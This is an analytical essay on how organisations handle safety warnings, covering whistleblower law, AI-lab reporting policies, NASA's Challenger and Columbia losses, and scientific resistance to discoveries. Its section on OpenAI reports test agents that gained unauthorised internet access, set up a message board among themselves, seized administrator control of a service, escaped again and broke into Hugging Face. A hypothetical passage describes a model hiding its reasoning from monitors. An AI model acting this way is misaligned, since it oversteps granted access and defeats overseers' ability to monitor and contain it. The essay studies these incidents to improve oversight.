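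Whether she was right about the drug is much less clear. Her 1998 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that liver scarring had worsened in 5 of 14 patients on deferiprone and in none of 12 on deferoxamine. If the two drugs were equally safe, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 25. That seems ample reason to tell patients about the risk, but it is far from proof. In 2002 Ian Wanless and colleagues, with funding from Apotex, compared earlier and later biopsies from 56 patients on deferiprone and found no progression. European regulators approved the drug in 1999 and the FDA did in 2011, both for patients for whom other treatment was inadequate. Some studies suggest it protects the heart better than deferoxamine. Olivieri still disagrees, and in 2019 she and two colleagues reported poor iron control and toxic effects in patients treated in Toronto.

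Nancy Olivieri's duty to tell the patients taking Apotex's drug in 1996 about her concerns depended on whether she had reasonable grounds at the time. If the hospital had owed her protection only if she was right, it might still not know whether to protect her. Apotex was entitled to dispute her analysis and pay for a better study, but it could have done both without threatening her.

The same holds for AI labs, because most people with a legitimate concern will turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, even a concern that two independent reviewers found convincing had only a 46 per cent chance of being valid. If a lab protected only employees who proved correct, someone raising that concern would be risking their career on a less than even chance of being right, and employees with weaker evidence would have a far lower chance.

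### Hotlines and anonymous reports

Companies whose employees make more use of internal hotlines tend to have less legal trouble, according to the largest study of the question, though managers sometimes treat a rise in reports as a bad sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used more than a million reports from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employers. They compared the volume of reports with the later legal records of the publicly traded American companies that had received them. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (roughly, moving from an average company to one with heavier use than about five-sixths of companies) was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over three years.

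This correlation may arise because well-run companies get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Most hotline reports concern colleagues' conduct, so the study offers little evidence on whether a hotline helps a lab find a dangerous property in a model. But it does undermine the idea that few hotline reports are a good sign.

Anonymous reports prove correct somewhat less often than signed ones. According to NAVEX's benchmark reports in recent years, investigators substantiate about half of signed reports and about a third of anonymous ones. Anonymity therefore roughly halves the odds that a report is right, a smaller change than in the earlier example, where one reviewer's rejection divided the odds by 4. Part of the difference may arise because investigators treat anonymous reports differently. In a 2011 experiment by James Hunton and Jacob Rose, members of corporate audit committees found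 an allegation less credible when it was anonymous and would have put fewer resources into investigating it.

Staying anonymous is also harder at a lab than at a bank with 50,000 staff. If only six people have seen the engineer's transcripts, anyone who reads a report describing them can guess who sent it. A vaguer report would protect her better but give the reviewer less to test.

Some advisers think employees should avoid internal channels. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people who report a concern start inside the company. If 95 per cent of whistleblowers had reported internally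 and made up 90 per cent of retaliation cases, their risk would be less than half that of people who went outside. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern doesn't depend on the statistic.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends financial rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting and advice for people still deciding whether to report. All 30 whistleblowers had spoken up, so the cases can't show how they differed from colleagues who stayed silent. Rewards would probably bring in more valid warnings and more mistaken ones, and a government office would need enough staff to examine both.

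### Non-disparagement agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from acknowledging that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them. According to AIWI, Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

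In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws covered reports of crimes but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Critics found the letter lacking in detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then acknowledged after publication that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model. Platformer also suggested that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, besides silencing some people, the agreements made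 those who did speak sound vague, which made their warnings easier to dismiss.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The policy OpenAI adopted in January 2026 covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It prohibits retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Many disputes would probably be about whether that exclusion applies, since a manager who resents a concern can express that resentment in a performance review.

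OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) says has existed since April 2024. The compliance team can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who filed the report. This matters for technical concerns because the first report rarely contains everything a reviewer needs. Staff may also go directly to a regulator without telling the company. They may not reveal trade secrets outside such protected disclosures, and OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

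The engineer would get weaker commitments than a colleague reporting fraud. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. In some cases, including harassment and retaliation, it may also check 30 to 45 days after the case whether the person has suffered for speaking up. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the person once the review has concluded, but sets no deadline.

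AIWI judged that the new version had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy any leading lab had published. But AIWI found no right of appeal, no figures on how the system performs and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from Legal and senior executives. Such a policy also gives employees few rights they could enforce in court. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

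### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in as an outside assessor.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, CBS News, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini, 2026), and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI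 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details, but employers often withhold them for legal and privacy reasons, so their absence is weak evidence about who is right.

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He regarded communicating with METR as his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he did so in discussion with board members and executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked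 the IT department to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The main factual dispute is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies as it went. An independent reviewer with access to the files could check which rules were in force on each date, who had approved the exchanges with outsiders, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes, since an employer can punish a real breach selectively. Without that evidence, outsiders can't say whether the dismissals were justified discipline, retaliation or some of each.

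The letter does not mention a formal report under the Raising Concerns Policy. Much of what the researchers describe was ordinary work with colleagues and outside experts, which OpenAI says is often the best way to handle safety concerns. Employees who raise concerns this way may therefore have fewer written records to rely on in a later dispute.

The dismissals may deter other staff even if they were justified. A colleague who knows only that three people working on safety lost their jobs at short notice will probably raise her estimate of *C*. OpenAI could reduce that effect without discussing the individuals by stating exactly what employees may share with outside safety organisations. The researchers asked for this in their letter.

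An earlier case left similar uncertainty. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that because retaliation is nearly impossible to prove in such cases, the remaining staff take them as a warning.

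### California's SB 53 and the European rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the act's main whistleblower section as enacted. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026.

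| | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help them report |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
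| What they must believe | Reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or breach | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |
| Internal channel | Anonymous, at developers above the revenue threshold | Confidential, at employers with 50 or more workers; each country decides whether they must accept anonymous reports |
| Reply to the reporter | An update every month | Acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback within 3 months |
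| Oversight inside the company | Officers and directors see reports and responses every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses | An impartial person or department follows up |
| Burden of proof | Once the employee shows that the report contributed to her treatment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway | The employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds |

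Neither law requires the employee to be correct. Olivieri could have met either law's standard of belief in 1996, although SB 53 does not cover drug trials.

California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be foreseeably capable of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves, one at a time, would probably fall outside this definition. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

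The engineer probably counts as a covered employee because her job is to check models for hazards, but the term is vague enough that a court may have to decide. Her claim less clearly describes a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Her 14 transcripts came from ordinary coding tasks, but they don't yet show intent to deceive or a catastrophic risk. If she reports anonymously, the lab must give her an update within a month, which may be after the release in ten days.

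An employee who warns that a model is dangerous has a stronger legal position if she can show that the lab broke its own published safety framework, since a large developer that does so violates SB 53. Any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities is protected, including those not covered by SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Staff therefore have a reason to report that "the company broke a rule" instead of "the model is dangerous", even when the danger is what worries them.

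LawAI also found that the act requires only good faith to use the anonymous channel but reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and, if their name leaks, have no retaliation claim under this section of the act.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often use them to test models. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the bill's amendments, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had noted that covering contractors could improve accountability but would cost companies more, because they might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. OpenAI's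 own policy does cover contractors. However, AIWI found that the policy does not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors, though the company may provide both in practice.

A company that retaliates faces a state penalty of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a large lab. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater deterrent. She can recover damages and legal fees, and can ask a judge to order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports received from covered employees, with limits to protect trade secrets and security.

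The European rules protect more people than SB 53 and, in some cases, a wider range of disclosures. They protect someone who goes to the press if the company or the authorities have failed to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. The main limitation of the European rules is that they cover only reports about breaches of law. This matters less for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report a failure to do either. However, the directive probably couldn't protect the job of a researcher employed in San Francisco. US federal law offers little protection to an employee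 whose concern involves no breach of existing law, and as of August 2026 Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

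## How warnings get lost between teams

An employee's warning still has to reach someone who can act on it. In the earlier example, a chain of three reviewers lost about half of the valid concerns because one of the reviewers found them unconvincing. Concerns can also get lost without anyone judging them.

Suppose the engineer posts her 14 transcripts in the channel of the team that runs the monitors. That team can improve a monitor but can't delay a release. A colleague there opens a ticket, finds no category for a model that hides its reasoning, and files it as a logging fault, which usually takes three weeks to fix. Her manager's weekly summary mentions "some gaps in reasoning logs, being looked into". A director condenses a dozen such summaries for the release meeting and writes that there are no blocking issues. Nobody has rejected her claim and everyone has done roughly what their job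 requires, but the people deciding on the release never hear of it.

### Structural secrecy and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, from her 1996 book about NASA's decision to launch Challenger, helps explain such losses. Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's structure keeps knowledge from the people who need it. Each specialised team has only part of the information, and that information is shortened as it moves up the hierarchy, so a warning can be lost even when nobody hides it. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, describes the problem as knowledge dispersed into silos, made worse by a tendency towards secrecy within them.

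Structural secrecy can leave each team with a part of a warning that looks less serious than the whole. Suppose one in every 250 unexplained events during testing comes before a serious escape, and three teams each notice something that is four times as likely before an escape as at other times. A team that knows only its own observation should put the chance of an escape at 1.6 per cent, just below the earlier table's 2 per cent threshold for restricting a model. If the observations are independent, someone who knows all three should put it at 20 per cent, which is enough to justify delaying a release by a month.

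Vaughan's other idea, the normalisation of deviance, is that people gradually come to treat departures from their own rules as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes this to production pressures, poor communication and workplace culture. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to erode at all. When they eroded on several flights that landed safely, NASA took the safe landings as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, objected that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong".

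The change is hard for insiders to notice because they compare each flight with the last few, which also had some erosion, and rarely with the original requirement.

### Columbia and the foam

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

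The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains the accident partly in Vaughan's terms. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of one chapter, so the report isn't independent support for her theory. But its history of the foam is detailed enough for readers to judge for themselves.

NASA's original design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris, and they required the heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, engineers had to replace more than 300 damaged tiles. Foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images. As shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to see foam strikes as a source of damage to repair between flights.

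NASA's labels for problems made it easier for warnings to get lost. A problem was "in-family" if NASA had met it before and believed it understood it. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not eliminate but considered tolerable, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. In 1992, one NASA office closed its file on a large foam loss as an accepted risk, and another closed its file on the same loss as not a safety issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the distinction between the two terms had blurred over the years.

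The choice of label mattered most in October 2002, when the shuttle Atlantis lost a foot-long piece of foam from the bipod ramp, a wedge near where the orbiter attaches to the tank. Whenever NASA had noticed foam missing from that spot before, it had declared an "in-flight anomaly", which someone had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. The analysts who reviewed the launch film recommended declaring one again. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, due in December, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. The rules did not require Columbia's pre-launch review to discuss an open action, and the review's documents do not discuss the foam.

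Managers cleared the shuttle flight before Columbia's last partly because foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the bipod ramp. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam there would stay on. The accident investigation board later counted seven losses from the ramp, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with images good enough to check, or about 10 per cent. The safe landings were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because even if each loss had a one in four chance of destroying the shuttle, four in a row would all be harmless almost a third of the time.

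### Three requests for images of the wing

Spaceflight Now reproduces the board's account of the flight. Analysts spotted the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The US military could photograph the wing in orbit, and three people asked for images. Bob Page, who led the film analysts, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale. Bob White, a manager at a contractor, asked Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle integration, on behalf of the engineers assessing the damage. Rodney Rocha, who co-led those engineers, emailed a manager in his engineering division, which was outside the mission's chain of command.

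Hale and Austin each phoned defence officials, who began preparing. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She never asked the team assessing the damage, and later said she had not known that it wanted images. NASA cancelled the request on January 22, within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers took this as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to Page's. They learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need. When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the images they needed to find out how bad it was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it because he did not want to go over his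 managers' heads.

A "mandatory need" might be a sensible test for a drastic step such as cutting a mission short, but taking a photograph only required turning the shuttle and interrupting some experiments. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for about 40 per cent of that risk. Debris therefore gave an average flight about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being lost, even when no one had seen a large piece of foam hit the wing. At that risk, by the earlier rule, a photograph was worth taking if failing to spot the damage would be at least 2,500 times as bad as interrupting the experiments.

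That holds only if a photograph could have helped. Ham thought nothing could be done about any damage, but the board described a rescue and repair scenario that might have saved the crew. When shuttles began flying again in 2005, NASA had crews inspect the heat shield on every mission.

The engineers finished most of their analysis by January 24. Their findings became simpler each time someone passed them on.

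| Time on January 24 | Form | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The engineers' briefing to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room | The analysis does not show a safety-of-flight issue, but nobody knows exactly where the foam hit, and the damage model has never dealt with anything so large |
| 8:00 | McCormack's spoken summary to the Mission Management Team, without the engineers' charts | Possibly significant tile damage, no sign of a burn-through, "a lot of uncertainty" |
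| 8:59 | An entry in the engineering support log | No safety-of-flight issue, but a good chance of tile repairs |
| Later | The official minutes of the 8:00 meeting | Nothing about the strike |

Three days later several engineers, including Rocha, agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, though many still wanted images. The damage model had predicted holes deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage, but it had done so for debris hundreds of times smaller. The managers on the Mission Management Team did not overrule a finding of danger, but they asked no technical questions, so they had no way of learning how weak the basis for the engineers' conclusion was.

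After foam struck the shuttle Columbia, one safety official heard that the strike was "in-family", meaning within NASA's past experience, and NASA's most senior safety official let the shuttle managers decide whether to seek images of the damage. An engineer at another NASA centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, in case the foam had damaged the landing gear. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of colleagues, but sent the worst ones only to his managers and a few others.

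### OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability. In its August technical report, OpenAI identifies three earlier points at which staff noticed something wrong.

Around May 26, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using a message board that agents had improvised. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found agents using a message board there too, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

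On July 5, after a shared software service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents got out by another route the next day. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

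In early July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet responders had identified such a board eight days before the July 5 alert, and another team had seen one in May. This closely fits Vaughan's description of structural secrecy.

How responders classified the incidents probably mattered as well. Models are supposed to attack things in a hacking test, so once responders had traced the June alert to one, the activity may have looked expected, much as a foam strike looked "in-family". In July, staff handled the incident competently as a software intrusion, closing the hole and telling the software's maker about it. But they couldn't tell from the fix whether the agents would look for another hole, and staff who study model behaviour are better placed to answer that. OpenAI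 acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, and it is adding an escalation protocol that also clarifies who may stop a test.

The evidence for normalisation of deviance is weaker. NASA had more than twenty years to get used to the foam, whereas OpenAI's three sightings fell within six weeks. OpenAI staff may have become used to models reaching the internet without permission, but an investigator would need to know how often it had happened before and how staff responded to establish that.

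In another case at the same company, a warning did lead to action. In July 2026, OpenAI described how an internal model that could work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened the safeguards. It credits this to the model being in only limited, monitored use at the time.

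### Two emails to executives

Some warnings at OpenAI did reach top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent them months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security protocols, according to Business Standard's reprint of the story (2026).

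OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. According to Yang Liang's (2026) summary of the story for the Chinese news site DoNews, Pusateri also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research.

OpenAI's executives did reply to the employees, although the headline says the company ignored them. Their reported reply was about the schedule and did not settle whether the monitoring was adequate. The employees may have had a good case, because OpenAI's tools raised alerts in June and early July, yet the company took eleven days to notice the escape that began on July 8. Structural secrecy doesn't explain this exchange, because the concern had already reached people who could act on it.

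Other staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, five people told Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the sources said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

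Most of these complaints were about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they were not predictions that models would break out of a test. Restricting access to prevent theft can also make structural secrecy worse. Employees worried that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, and OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. That makes spying harder, but it also makes it harder for one team to learn that another has seen the same odd behaviour.

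### What the staff could have known

Asking how many similar signs proved harmless helps guard against hindsight. In Columbia's case, debris had hit the shuttle on every earlier flight and none had been lost to it, so the managers' confidence was understandable. But the film analysts had never seen such a large piece hit the orbiter so late in the ascent, and an engineering manager had at first classed the strike as "out-of-family". Both facts were available on the second day of the flight.

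OpenAI has not made public the number of similar but harmless alerts. US Representative Greg Casar asked the company how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or testing. He complained that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activities in May and June but declined to describe or count them. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that the company had given the outside assessors METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the operation. If so, the assessors could study the break-in but not compare it with weeks when alerts turned out to be harmless.

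The count matters most for the decision of June 27. Suppose staff should pause a test when the chance of a real escape is at least 2 per cent, the same threshold used for restricting a model in the earlier table. The on-call staff should then have paused the test if one in 40 such alerts (2.5 per cent) comes before a real escape, but letting it run was reasonable if only one in 400 (0.25 per cent) does. At that lower rate, a company that paused for every alert would rarely finish a hacking test, and nearly all the pauses would be for false alarms.

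How common an alert is also depends on which alerts count as similar. Suspicious network traffic may be common during hacking tests, but it is probably much rarer when the agents are also leaving each other messages and a colleague saw disallowed internet access a month earlier. The on-call staff knew about the messages, but they could have learned about the internet access only if the team that saw it in May had told them or left a record they could search. Nobody could have expected them to foresee that agents would find another unknown flaw, or that Hugging Face would be the target.

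The decision to resume testing on July 7 is harder to defend. Casar's letter says the tests continued after each alert, but OpenAI's dates imply a short interruption. By the time testing resumed, responders had confirmed that agents had taken control of part of the company's own research infrastructure, which was stronger evidence than one ambiguous alert among many. Even without hindsight, they could have asked what the same agents would do once that route was closed.

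## Observations that conflict with accepted theory or with the metrics

A warning can reach the right person and still be dismissed because it conflicts with what that person believes. Experts tend to doubt an observation that no accepted theory explains, and managers tend to doubt an employee's impression of a product when it conflicts with test scores. They often have good reason, since many such observations turn out to be errors. But scientists have also rejected good data because they disliked the theory presented with it.

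### Barber on why scientists resist discoveries

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber pointed out in the journal *Science* that scholars had studied how churches and ideologies resisted discoveries but had paid much less attention to how scientists did. The sources of resistance he listed include scientists' theories, religious beliefs and views about proper method, any of which a discovery may contradict. In 1900, for example, the Royal Society told the statistician Karl Pearson that it wanted papers to keep mathematics apart from biology.

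Other sources of resistance are social. Scientists take less notice of people with low professional standing, outsiders to their speciality and members of rival schools, and older scientists may resist younger ones. Barber retold a story about a paper that the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His name had somehow come off the paper, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

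A reviewer can defend relying on an established theory because it sums up a great deal of earlier evidence, but relying on the author's rank is harder to defend. The colleagues of the engineer with the 14 transcripts could ask themselves whether they would rerun her 400 tasks if the head of research had made the same claim. Barber did not think his examples proved that scientists resist more discoveries than they accept, or that they are less open-minded than other people.

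### Polanyi's defence of rejecting implausible work

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that science could not work without some of this resistance. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) made plausibility the first test of a scientific contribution. He argued that cranks, frauds and bunglers would swamp the journals if editors did not reject papers whose conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge. He accepted that editors would sometimes reject good work too, and thought the risk worth taking.

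Polanyi's example involved another Lord Rayleigh, the son of the one in Barber's story. In 1947 the younger Rayleigh published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire seemed to give it far more energy than anyone thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could not find fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi later found a possible explanation and concluded that the physicists had missed nothing by ignoring the result.

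Bayes' rule shows why people who reject a result that contradicts a well-supported theory could be right, even if they can't find the error. Suppose the theory has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong on some point. If it is wrong, a careful experiment will contradict it. If it is right, the experiment will still contradict it one time in 50, because of a mistake that nobody can find. A contradictory result then raises the odds that the theory is wrong from 1:999 to 50:999, which leaves about a 95 per cent chance that it is right.

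In September 2011, the OPERA team in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Chance could not explain the result, but hardly any physicists believed it. The team published the measurement, asked others to look for mistakes and deliberately offered no theory to account for it. A few months later, the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had distorted the timing.

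Polanyi knew that scientists could reject good work too, because they had rejected his own early theory of adsorption, the process by which gases stick to solid surfaces. In the 1910s he proposed that a surface attracts gas molecules over some distance, so they can form a thick layer. The American chemist Irving Langmuir argued instead for a layer one molecule deep, held by short-range forces like those in chemical bonds. According to *The Advantage and Disadvantage of Peripheral Ignorance* (2010), Polanyi was working in Hungary, far from the centre of the field, and had not heard of Langmuir's theory.

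Polanyi's theory fitted the measurements, but it needed a kind of attraction that the physics of the time did not seem to allow. When he defended the theory in Berlin in the early 1920s, Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber thought he had disregarded what physicists knew about the structure of matter. By Polanyi's own account, his career barely survived. In 1930 he and the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show that suitable forces exist, but chemists kept neglecting the theory for many more years.

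Polanyi told this story in *Science* in 1963 and defended the people who had rejected him. He thought scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong, even when they cannot say why, or they would spend all their time chasing errors. In a passage that Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi called the authority of scientific opinion "indispensable" but its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He mainly wanted scientists to admit that they work this way.

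Polanyi's defence applies only partly to an AI lab. Ignoring Rayleigh risked delaying a discovery, whereas ignoring a valid safety warning may let people come to harm. Outsiders also usually can't rerun an AI lab's tests, while any laboratory that took Rayleigh's result seriously could repeat his work. Polanyi was also defending how scientists spend scarce time. A 5 per cent chance that a strange result is real may be too low to justify a year's work in physics, but it easily justifies an afternoon of rerunning tasks. If nobody has checked a claim, that is little evidence against it, because, as *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* points out, most scientists have little career incentive to examine unconventional ideas.

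### Semmelweis and the two Vienna clinics

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by trainee midwives. The day and hour a woman arrived largely decided which clinic she went to. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed far more women in the doctors' clinic. In the midwives' clinic the death rate stayed at around 3 to 4 per cent, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*.

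Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the doctors' clinic, could not explain the gap. He had women there give birth on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, but this made no difference. Then in March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Doctors and students often went from autopsies to examining women in labour, but trainee midwives did not attend autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands, and in mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

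Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the monthly figures for the doctors' clinic.

| Period | Conditions in the doctors' clinic | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | No chlorine washing | 2,117 of 18,793 women | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | No chlorine washing, few autopsies by the assistant and students | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
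| April 1847 | No chlorine washing, Semmelweis back as assistant | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Washing begins in the middle of the month | 36 of 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, the death rate was 1.3 per cent in both clinics.

Many critics accepted these deaths and survivals as fact. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translated an 1850 editorial from the *Gazette médicale de Paris* that called the fall in deaths remarkable but denied that it proved anything about washing. The editorial's writer argued that epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably, so something else might have caused the fall. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection.

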